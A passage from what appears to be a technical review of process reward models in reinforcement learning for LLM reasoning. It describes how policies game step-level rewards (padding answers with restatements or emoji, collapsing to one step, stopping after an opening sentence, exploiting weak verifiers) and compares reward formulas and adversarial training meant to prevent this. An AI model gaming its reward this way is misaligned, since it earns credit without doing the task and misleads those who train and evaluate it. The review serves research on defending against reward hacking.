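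A rubric doesn't necessarily produce a step-level reward, even if some of its criteria concern particular steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that existing methods merge the verdicts on the criteria into one score for the whole response and apply it equally to every token. Models can also exploit rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. This happened even with a stronger grader, so the rubric itself must have left out something that mattered.

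### What a single large run can establish

DeepSeekMath-V2 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 both scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems, though a language model graded one of Nvidia's six solutions. DeepSeek had trained its model against a learned proof verifier. Nvidia's model had no reinforcement learning stage for proofs, and learned from 816,000 examples of proof writing and checking that a larger DeepSeek model had generated. These results don't show that the verifier accounts for DeepSeek's score or that training without one works as well, because the models also differ in size, data and search method, and Nvidia's may have inherited abilities that its teacher gained from reinforcement learning.

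Pan and colleagues describe this as a general problem with research on rewards, because the algorithm, data, labels and sampling method all affect the result, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to the reward.

Moshkov and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They started from one 550-billion-parameter model, trained one copy on worked examples and another by reinforcement learning with the proof reward, and ran the same search with each model. On 30 practice problems, the jury gave the original 162 of 210 points, the copy trained on examples 165, and the reinforcement-learning copy 180. Training against a learned judge seems to have helped, and it certainly didn't cause a collapse like those in the smaller runs. But each model also checked its own proofs during the search, so the gain could come from better writing or better checking. They didn't train a copy with a different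 reward, such as one that scored each step.

A developer reporting no exploitation is weak evidence that none occurred. Companies have more reason to describe a method that worked than the failed attempts before it, and DeepSeek's list of failures is useful partly because such lists are unusual. Even a clear decision can be hard to interpret. For instance, Nvidia dropped the self-assessment from DeepSeek's reward, but Moshkov and colleagues do not explain why.

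### Who trains on step scores in late 2026

In the large runs described here, developers scored final answers, whole proofs, whole programs or whole responses. None of these runs used a PRM's step scores as the reward, and when Nvidia wanted finer feedback, it used a teacher model. This suggests that PRMs are not a standard part of the published recipes. However, the survey of rubric methods describes the practices behind Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as "only partially documented", so some of these developers may score individual steps without publishing the details.

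The recipes also come from companies that release their models' weights, and they don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models. OpenAI's 2023 study of process supervision left out reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that the company trains its current models on step scores, or that it tried this and stopped.

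## Training experiments that change how step scores become reward

None of the large published recipes uses step scores as the reward, but several research groups have tried to make them usable at a smaller scale. Most have kept an existing PRM and changed how its scores affect training. This is the easiest remedy to try because it needs no new labels, and the failed runs suggest that the formula for turning scores into reward is often at fault. Some of these changes stop an exploit, while others only delay it or move it elsewhere. A PRM must also provide something that checking the answers does not.

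### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues, whose policy padded its answers with single words and an emoji, proposed two remedies in the same 2024 paper. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0).$$

Each step's reward is now zero or negative. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.8 (the paper does not state the value used). The running example's scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding three padding steps that each score 0.9 leaves the total at −0.5.

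Clip instead gives the policy an incentive to write less. The step rewards can total at most zero, and any answer with no step below the threshold reaches that total, even if it stops after an opening sentence. In these runs a correct answer also received a reward of 5, which a policy loses by stopping early, so stopping early increases expected reward only on problems that the policy is unlikely to solve.

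The second remedy, *Delta*, rewards the difference between neighbouring scores. For an answer with $n$ steps,

$$r'_k=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<n-1,\\ r_{n-1} & \text{if } k=n-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k=n.\end{cases}$$

The last step gets a step reward of 0 because the correctness reward already covers it. The step rewards in the running example are 0.1, 0.8 and 0, which total 0.9. With padding, they are 0.1, 0.5, −0.6, 0, 0.9 and 0, which also total 0.9. All the scores after the first cancel out, so the total equals the first step's score however long the answer is.

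Delta's fixed total doesn't completely remove the incentive to pad, because PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. A theorem in the paper shows that those rewards add up to the step's own score plus the correctness reward. In the padded example, the credits from the PRM are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. This solves the main problem with the sum, where a step's credit also included the scores of later steps. But one more restatement still gets a credit of 0.9 from the PRM, while a final step gets none. If the answer is equally likely to be correct either way, training still favours adding the restatement over finishing.

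Applying Clip and then Delta removes that reason, because no clipped score is above zero. The table shows accuracy on MATH for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correctness only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
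| Correctness and raw step scores (after one pass) | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse over five passes through the training problems. It is less clear whether they make the PRM worth using. Gao, Xu and colleagues tried the combination on six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Greedy accuracy on MATH was on average 0.4 points higher than with training on correctness alone, though it was lower for one model. Sampled accuracy improved for all six, by 1.2 points on average. The chance that at least one of 16 samples was right changed by only 0.1 points. The step scores seem to have made the policies more consistent on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

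The researchers also found that dividing each score by the number of steps was insufficient, because repeating a solution's last sentence enough times still raised its score.

### Credit from the worst step

Cheng and colleagues designed PURE around the way people often use PRMs to rank finished answers, by the lowest step score. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

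$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)=r_w & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

The steps before $w$ get the same credit as $w$ because they led to it, while later steps get none because they cannot change the minimum. In the running example, each of the three steps gets 0.3, and padding appended after them gets 0. Under the sum, the same padding raises the first step's credit from 2.0 to 4.7.

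To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the step scores and let the usual algorithm add them up:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores, and the weights add up to 1. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the sum of the rescaled scores approaches the minimum score. The researchers set $T$ to 0.1. In the running example, this gives the step that scored 0.3 99% of the weight, and the total is 0.305.

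Padding raises this total only slightly, to 0.309, because the formula is a weighted mean that approximates the minimum. A step that scores 0.9 has about one four-hundredth of the weight of a step that scores 0.3, so the policy would need roughly 400 padding steps to bring the total to 0.6. Their own PRM gives bad steps negative scores, which widens the gap and makes padding even less effective. The effect depends on the temperature, however, and at $T=1$ just three padding steps would raise the total from 0.59 to 0.73.

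The same rule stops rewarding planning without solving. In the nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number, summing the step scores gave all three planning steps positive credit. At PURE's training temperature, the rule gives each of the first five steps about −0.66, each of the next two −0.58 and each of the last two −0.01, before the comparison with other answers. Training therefore discourages every step up to the worst one.

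However, this also loses much of the detail that makes a PRM attractive. The paper illustrates the method at $T=1$, where the first wrong step gets the largest penalty (−0.32) and the opening step gets a smaller one (−0.14). At $T=0.1$, the three sound planning steps are penalised as heavily as the first mistake. An outcome reward would also penalise them equally. The main difference is that PURE does not penalise the steps after the worst one.

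#### How much the minimum helped

When Cheng and colleagues trained with PRM scores alone, switching from the sum of the step scores to their minimum delayed the collapse from about training step 25 to step 270. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks. All runs that used the PRM took the minimum. The last column leaves out AMC23, for reasons explained below.

| Training reward | Reported average | Average without AMC23 |
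|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| PRM only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Verifiable only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| PRM, plus verifiable on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The PRM-only figure seems to be an arithmetic error. The five scores in that row average 48.3, so the PRM only matched answer checking.

Most of the combined reward's 5-point lead over the verifiable-only reward comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined run solved 33 of 40 problems and the verifiable-only run solved 24. Without AMC23, the lead shrinks to about 0.6 points. The result still doesn't look like a fluke, because the combined reward also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other starting models, and by more than 3 points for both when AMC23 is left out.

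These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the PRM-only figure doesn't reflect that run's final collapse. The result shows that a PRM can replace known answers as the training reward for a while, but a developer still needs some problems with known answers to choose which checkpoint to keep.

The strongest argument for the PRM is that training needs fewer known answers and fewer steps. The combined run used known answers to about 800 problems, while the verifiable-only run used answers to all 8,000. Runs with a PRM also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps, though this doesn't count the compute needed to run the PRM. A run with the same 800 answers and no PRM would show how much the step scores contributed.

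The best temperature is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues report that 0.1 worked best, giving a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model an average of 45.6, compared with 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1. But the five scores for 0.1 exactly match the main results for a run with the PRM alone, while the runs at the other two temperatures supposedly used the combined reward. If the 0.1 row is mislabelled, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

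Using the lowest step score as the reward only delays exploitation, because it stops the model from gaining reward by padding but still rewards leaving out the solution. Adding a correctness reward discourages this, since a response without a solution doesn't earn it. In the run that combined both rewards at their normal scale, correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems were enough to keep training stable, although a run with doubled PRM scores later collapsed into repetition.

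### Conditional reward models

A different approach is to train a reward model whose scores are easier to combine. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a *conditional reward model*, which estimates the probability $h_t$ that step $t$ is where the reasoning first goes wrong, given that it has not gone wrong already. "Wrong" here means that the attempt can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that an answer with $n$ steps stays on course throughout is

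$$S_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t),$$

and the reward for each step is $r_t=\log(1-h_t)$. The rewards therefore add up to $\log S_n$. In training, the model learns to make $S_n$ high for solutions with right answers and low for those with wrong ones, and to identify the step where a failed solution went wrong.

This directly solves the problem with the sum. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. If the running example's scores are values of $1-h_t$, the total reward is −1.53, the logarithm of the scores' product (0.216). Adding three padding steps lowers the total to −1.85. A perfect model would give harmless padding a reward of zero, because restating a fact can't ruin a solution.

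The table uses the running example to compare the rules, ignoring any correctness reward. The last column shows the reward for the first step if the policy stopped after it.

| Rule | Original | Padded | First step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Clip, $\eta=0.8$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| PURE, $T=0.1$ | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.9 |
| Conditional | −1.53 | −1.85 | −0.11 |

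Under Clip, PURE and the conditional model, stopping after the first step earns more reward than the full attempt. Delta is a narrow exception, because a two-step answer with the same first step would also earn 0.9.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify their reward with *potential-based shaping*, a classic method of adding intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Each step earns the change in some measure of progress, here $\log S_t$, so the added rewards sum to the progress at the end minus the progress at the start. They leave the ranking of policies unchanged only if the final progress value is the same for every finished answer, but here it differs. When training uses no verifiable reward, those differences are the entire reward. The guarantee therefore does not protect against a policy that exploits errors in $S_n$.

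A response that only promises to solve the problem has not made the right answer unreachable, so under the model's definition it gets a small $h_1$ and almost the highest possible reward. Training on final outcomes could teach the model to give unfinished answers lower scores, but only if the training data includes such answers and the model can detect that they have ended. The data came from Math-Shepherd, which consists of attempts at full solutions.

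Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared reward models in reinforcement learning without known answers. A policy trained with their reward model performed about as well as one trained on verifiable rewards, while the other reward models' scores kept rising as accuracy fell. All the reward models used the same data and starting model, which makes the comparison fairer.

The conditional model also benefited more than the other reward models when best-of-N selection had more candidates to choose from. On MATH-500 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy rose from 53.0% with 8 candidates to 56.6% with 128. An ordinary PRM's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 54.6%, and an outcome reward model's fell from 51.6% to 49.2%. This is consistent with the conditional model making fewer systematic errors, but best-of-N selection can't test how it scores empty answers that the language model doesn't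 already write.

The claim of robustness is therefore plausible when a model pads its solutions, but it remains unproven when a model leaves parts of them out. An easy test would be to score a few opening sentences on their own before training and compare their scores with those of complete, correct solutions.

### Letting the answer decide first

Where answers can be checked, designers often add a weighted PRM score to the correctness reward. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse data, uses

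$$R=(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance. If the PRM's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the method overwrites it with the outcome. A wrong answer can then no longer gain from a final step that sounds convincing.

Padding can still raise the reward, however, because replacing one step's score lets the policy keep earning reward from the others. If the running example's answer is wrong and a wrong outcome counts as 0, its last score becomes 0 and the mean is 0.567. In the padded version, only the last added step's score is replaced, and the mean is 0.633.

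A *gate* withholds the learned reward completely unless the answer is right. *ReCode* trains models to write code with

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{out}}+\mathbf 1\{R_{\text{out}}=1\}\times R_{\text{proc}},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is a learned score between 0 and 1. An earlier version of the paper called this rule Posterior-GRPO. The learned model scores the reasoning as a whole, so it is not a PRM in the strict sense, but the gate would work in the same way with a trace score.

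Suppose the trace score is the mean. Excluding the format reward, a wrong version of the running example earns 0 with or without padding, while a right version earns 1.667 without padding and 1.783 with it. Because of the gate, padding raises the reward only for right answers. It can still waste text, but it can't make a wrong answer beat a right one. GRPO can still magnify small differences in reward when every answer in a group is right.

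The paper compared the gate with two looser rules over 500 training steps. When the learned score was added directly to the reward, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance stagnated. Scaling the score by the share of tests passed worked better than adding it directly, but not as well as the gate. With the gate, the learned score grew slowly as the policy improved.

The gated reward also did better than test results alone. Average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter coding model was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on test results and 58.5% after training with the gated score. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model trained with the gated score gave answers 23.4% shorter than those of the model trained on test results alone, so it does not seem to have learned to pad correct answers. On mathematics the average rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, though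 nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from solving two more AIME problems.

The learned score helped surprisingly much, given that the reward model picked the better of two pieces of reasoning only 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Part of the benefit may come simply from giving right answers different rewards, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical rewards. But the gate worked less well when a general outcome reward model replaced the specialised one, which suggests that the content of the scores matters too. A run with random scores behind the gate would show how much the content matters.

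A gate also depends on how accurate its checker is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs with a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually right fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats showed the same pattern. This was a severe test, because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training. Checking a mathematical answer exactly is much safer, but a weak test suite for code could also let wrong programs through the gate.

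### Filtering answers instead of rewarding them

A verifiable reward reinforces bad reasoning when it leads to a correct answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about how many weighings it takes to find a counterfeit coin among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which is not useful because the two sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine. The solution still reaches the correct answer of two weighings.

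Their method, PROF, uses a PRM to choose which answers to train on, and then rewards those answers only for correctness. For each problem, the policy writes more answers than the training step needs. The method separates right from wrong answers and calculates a consistency score for each:

$$c=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t-\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{n=1 \text{ or } n\ge H\}\right]\times r_{\text{out}},$$

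where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The term with $\lambda$ penalises answers that have only one step or at least $H$ steps. Among right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest consistency. It keeps wrong answers either at random or by their ranking, and aims for equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

If the answer in the running example is correct, padding raises its mean score from 0.667 to 0.783 and makes it more likely to pass the filter. Once an answer passes, a higher PRM score adds no further reward, and the step limit restricts how much padding is possible, so the incentive to pad is much weaker than with a direct reward. The same penalty applies to the one-step exploit.

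Ye, Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 2,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's Claude as the judge. Of the right answers, 26.3% contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Random selection would have removed about 50%, so the PRM helps, but not by much. The flawed share of the right answers fell from 26% to about 18%, and roughly two-thirds of the discarded answers were sound.

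In training, PROF improved accuracy by almost 2 points more than the baselines when the methods used the same amount of compute or the same number of answers per problem. Ye, Yu and colleagues also report better intermediate reasoning, and less dependence on a strong PRM than when the scores enter the reward directly. A PRM should ideally bring these gains when answers can already be checked, since final-answer accuracy alone doesn't measure whether the reasoning has become sounder.

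It is unclear which wrong answers PROF is meant to keep. According to the abstract, it keeps those with weak step scores. But the formula gives a wrong answer a lower consistency score when its steps score higher, and the ranked version keeps the wrong answers with the lowest consistency. Taken literally, this would train the policy to avoid the wrong answers whose steps score highest. That might help against persuasive errors, but it could also discourage sound reasoning that ends in a small slip. The ambiguity doesn't affect the version that keeps wrong answers at random.

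### Format rules and a single verdict

Rahman and colleagues rely on a simpler safeguard, the format rules that stopped their policy from appending easy problems. Their most thoroughly tested reward is

$$R=\mathbf 1\{\text{valid format}\}\times y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the generative PRM's final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The PRM's step judgements don't enter the reward. Padding the running example earns nothing unless it changes the verdict from no to yes.

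Over six benchmarks, the policy trained with this reward averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for one trained by checking its answers against known ones. The gap is about the same when accuracy is averaged over 16 attempts per problem (45.2% against 41.4%), so it doesn't come from luck on a single attempt. Random rewards produced no improvement, so not just any reward would have worked with this model.

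A learned verdict could be a better reward than a check against the true answer if it rejects lucky guesses. The PRM is also twice the size of the policy and learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model, so it may pass on some of the larger models' ability to the policy. The explanations it writes before each judgement seem to matter. A version without them scored 44.1% in the main test and slightly below the answer-trained policy over 16 attempts. The comparison is also not perfectly matched, because the formula for the answer-checking reward has no format rule.

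A format rule that gives the lowest possible reward to every response without a final answer might also help prevent empty answers. Cheng and colleagues used no format reward, so only the correctness reward prevented their policy from replying "Happy Birthday." With the rule, the policy might learn to write a bare guess instead, but a PRM can at least give an unsupported guess a low score. None of these studies reports a run that uses the minimum and such a rule without checking answers.

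Rahman and colleagues also mention step penalties as a remedy for answers with far too many steps or only one. They give no formula for the penalties and report no run that isolates their effect. A penalty for each extra step would discourage splitting but could encourage one-step answers, so the two exploits need different corrections. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

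Rahman and colleagues compared reward formulas using the same PRM, which gives the most direct evidence on whether step judgements improve on a verdict on the whole answer. The final verdict alone gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three benchmarks. Selective advantage, which uses the step judgements to decide which steps to reinforce or discourage, reached 44.0%. A weighted mixture of whole-answer and step-level credit made almost no difference (41.2%), and adding the share of correct steps to the reward lowered accuracy. The most accurate formula was also one of those that led to inflated step counts when there was no step penalty.

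## Experiments that retrain, combine or replace the reward model

Changing the formula that converts step scores into reward can make padding useless, but it doesn't correct the PRM's own mistakes. If the PRM gives a persuasive but wrong step a score of 0.95, most formulas pass part of that error on to the policy. Some researchers have therefore trained the PRM on harder mistakes, updated it as the policy changes, combined it with other models, or replaced it with a different kind of verifier.

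Few studies that retrain, combine or replace the reward model have checked whether the new one remains reliable during reinforcement learning. Of the 58 studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

### Training a PRM against an opponent

A PRM that learns from a fixed set of mistakes may miss new ones. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM together with an opponent that keeps inventing mistakes. The opponent, called the generator, takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it to contain an error. The PRM then judges whether the rewritten step is correct. Both are Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and they take turns learning from these payoffs:

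| Rewritten step | PRM accepts it | PRM rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Generator +1, PRM −1 | Generator 0, PRM +1 |
| Still correct | Generator −1, PRM +1 | Generator −1, PRM −1 |

The generator's errors became subtler over time. In one published example, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the first roll changes some of them. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found that the chance of rolling a 2 next is 1/3 if the first roll was odd and 1/6 if it was even. But it weighted the two cases equally, although an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, and got 1/4 instead of 2/9.

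A program labels each rewritten step by comparing it with the reference step, so nobody has to mark errors by hand. It checks whether the two are algebraically equivalent and give the same numbers, and looks for division by zero, inconsistent units and theorems used where their conditions don't hold. This method can mislabel a correct step that differs from the reference, for example one that calculates a different but equally useful quantity.

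The program also rejects a rewritten step unless it is between half and twice as long as the original and its edit distance from the original is at most 35%. The published late-stage example changes far more than that, so the limit may have been looser in practice. Whatever the limit was, the generator rewrites only one step at a time, so it can't pad a solution, merge all the steps into one, or stop after an opening sentence. The PRM therefore isn't trained against the exploits that policies have most often found in training.

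#### What the convergence theorem covers

Juneja and colleagues prove that a version of the game, with penalties that keep both players close to their starting models, converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The theorem treats a strategy as a set of probabilities over possible outputs, but training adjusts a network's weights. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that training may therefore never reach the equilibrium.

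The proof also has a gap. Its convergence claim relies on each player's objective being well behaved when the other player's strategy is fixed. This isn't enough in a game that is not zero-sum, because the players' effects on each other can outweigh the penalties. Here the payoffs are as large as 1, and the penalties have a weight of only 0.01.

An equilibrium of this game does not have to include a good PRM either. The generator always gets a higher reward for a wrong step (0 or 1) than for a correct one (−1). Once it writes only wrong steps, a PRM that rejects everything does as well as a perfect one. Juneja and colleagues avoid this in practice by taking half of the PRM's training steps from correct reference solutions, which are not part of the game in the theorem.

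#### How large the gains are

The main test was PRM-guided search, in which a separate language model, the solver, wrote up to five versions of each step. Juneja and colleagues report that their PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average over the best earlier training method, ReST-MCTS, and by 5.3 points on problems unlike those in its training data.

Neither figure matches the paper's results table. Most of the averages in the table are not plain means of the five benchmarks, but they fit a pooled count of about 850 problems in which larger benchmarks count for more. Recomputing all of them this way gives the following gains over ReST-MCTS, in percentage points:

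| Solver | From the printed averages | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 4.6 | 2.4 |

An unweighted average of the five benchmarks gives almost the same overall gain, 2.3 points. The large discrepancy for Gemma 3 27B seems to come from a misprinted digit, because the table lists an average of 72.6 for ReST-MCTS but the individual scores give 82.6. Juneja and colleagues argue that PRMs trained on fixed data stop helping stronger solvers, and their main evidence is that ReST-MCTS fell 7.6 points behind prompting with Gemma 3 27B. With the corrected average, ReST-MCTS is about 2 points ahead.

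The 5.3-point gain also seems to belong to a different benchmark. The paper reports it for JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, but the mean gain there is 3.1 points, compared with 5.2 on OlympiadBench. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, the new PRM did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS. These results still support the claim that adversarial training helps with unfamiliar problems, but the benefit is smaller than the paper reports.

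#### A training run without a check for exploits

Guided search doesn't show whether a PRM resists exploitation, because the solver never learns from the scores. Juneja and colleagues also trained a policy, Gemma 3 12B, using GRPO, with the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% after training on correctness alone and 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS PRM.

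This result is encouraging because summing the step scores had ruined other policies. But the PRM trained without an opponent didn't ruin its policy either, so the run may have been too short, or changed the policy too little, to cause exploitation. It updated only small add-on matrices (LoRA) and penalised drift from the starting model. The paper reports no reward curves, answer lengths or step counts, so readers can't tell whether padding had begun.

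### Repairing known exploits

Shihab and Afrin used the exploits from their search to repair Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. With $x$ again for a correct trace and $\tau(x)$ for its edited, wrong version, their training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\lambda}{|A|}\sum_{(x,\tau)\in A}\max\{0,\;S(\tau(x))-S(x)+m\},$$

where $A$ is the set of exploits, $S$ is the trace score, and $m$ is the margin by which the correct trace should win. The first term keeps the PRM's scores on ordinary traces close to their original values. Without it, the PRM could satisfy the second term in ways that damage its other judgements.

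They set $m$ to 0.10. In the earlier exploit example, a correct trace scores 0.8 and its padded, wrong version scores 0.856, so the pair adds 0.156 to the sum. If the correct trace's score stays at 0.8, the pair adds nothing once the wrong version scores 0.70 or less.

To test the repair on new problems, they split 107 GSM8K problems into groups of 53 and 54. They collected 20 exploits from the first group and fine-tuned the PRM on them for 60 steps. They then searched the second group for new exploits, using both the repaired PRM and the original. The table compares the original with three repaired versions.

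| Measure | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 8 of 54 (14.8%) | 2 to 4 of 54 (3.7–7.4%) |
| Average best gain | 0.021 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.915–0.935 |
| Brier score | 0.342 | 0.365–0.385 |

The repaired PRMs also ranked traces better, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The repair made exploits rarer, but the largest remaining gain was still 53% to 64% of the original. A policy that found the exploit producing that gain could use it in every answer.

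The Brier score is the average squared difference between a trace's score and its correctness (1 or 0), so lower is better. It got worse because the repair raised scores for both correct and incorrect traces. An equal rise does little harm in GRPO, but it matters more if a designer adds the PRM score to another reward or accepts answers above a fixed threshold.

#### Which exploits to train on

Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to collect a varied set of exploits, but the variety didn't help. PRMs repaired with exploits from random edits, an exhaustive search or a search for the largest gains did at least as well, leaving exploits on 2 of the 54 problems. These methods found only 13 training pairs, compared with 20 for MAP-Elites. Fine-tuning on ordinary traces alone changed nothing, so the benefit came from training on exploits.

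All 20 MAP-Elites exploits came from a single type of edit, verification padding, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairing one type of exploit protects against another. A test with new wording was also uninformative, because the new wording worked on even the original PRM for only about 4% of problems. A designer can also counter this type of exploit without retraining, by using the minimum step score instead of the mean.

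A repair is most useful if it covers the exploits that a policy will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether these exploits can be predicted when a language model judges final answers. Before training, the researchers measured how often the judge accepted each kind of bad answer and how often the starting policy wrote it. Together, the two rates separated the kinds that were exploited from those that weren't with an AUROC of 0.974 over 24 runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone reached 0.937, and its overall accuracy only 0.379, worse than guessing. Nobody has published the same test for PRMs, but both rates are easy to measure.

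Shihab and Afrin did not train a policy against the repaired PRM. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Checking the Checkers* that fine-tuned a language-model judge on text known to fool it. The repair cut the average number of wrong answers the judge accepted during GRPO training from 655 to 42, and it prevented all eight collapses that the original judge's mistakes had caused. A new search still found text that fooled the repaired judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. Repair can evidently protect a training run without removing every weakness, at least when the policy doesn't search as hard as an attacker would.

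### Evidence from outcome reward models

Researchers have tested adversarial training more thoroughly on outcome reward models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very poorly. For an answer $y$, the attacker earns

$$\begin{cases} R_1(y)-\lambda R_2(y) & \text{if } R_1(y)>T,\\ R_1(y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

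where $R_1$ is the target model's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers. They set $\lambda$ to about 10, so most of the attacker's reward comes from displeasing the second model. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer that fails to impress the target always earns less.

The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One rewarded answers that just repeated the prompt, another rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges rated the attacker's answer worse than an ordinary one in 79% to 100% of the cases they examined.

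Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with better ordinary answers, added the pairs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and retrained it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The main benefit for policies trained against the new reward model was that they stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their peak performance was only slightly higher.

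The whole process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding many more adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The method also can't find an exploit that fools both reward models.

Scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, even though training became much more stable. A similar benchmark test of a PRM could easily miss an improvement in robustness.

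*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports these findings with Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. When the reward model had been adversarially trained, the policies drifted less from their starting models, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

Juneja and colleagues adapted Bukharin and colleagues' method to PRMs as a baseline. With Gemma 3 27B as the solver, this baseline averaged 59.9%, compared with 85.2% for their own method. But simply prompting the solver to judge its own steps reached 80.4%, so the adapted version probably didn't work properly.

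Bukharin and colleagues used an attacker that can rewrite a whole answer, and they tested the result in training, but their reward model gives each answer a single score. Juneja and colleagues trained a PRM, but against an opponent that rewrites single steps. Neither study trained a PRM against an attacker that writes whole traces, which would combine the strengths of both.

### Updating the reward model during training

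Even an adversarially trained PRM stays fixed while the policy changes. Continuing to train it on the policy's latest answers could address this, but requires new labels throughout the run. PRIME, a 2025 method, needs no step labels. It trains its PRM on whether each final answer was right and derives finer-grained scores from that model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the PRIME study found that a PRM that was not updated became less accurate as training went on.

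*Cooper* (2025) shows that updating the reward model during training can prevent a collapse in accuracy, though its reward model scores whole answers rather than steps. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly 1.0. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The other policy was almost as accurate before its collapse, so here too the gain was in stability.

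Human feedback can provide the labels if people write it in a reusable form. Wang and colleagues trained language models to compare two answers and write a critique, and they had human critiques for part of their data. For that part, they compared each new critique with the human one and used the result to update a second model, which then scored critiques on the rest of the data. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

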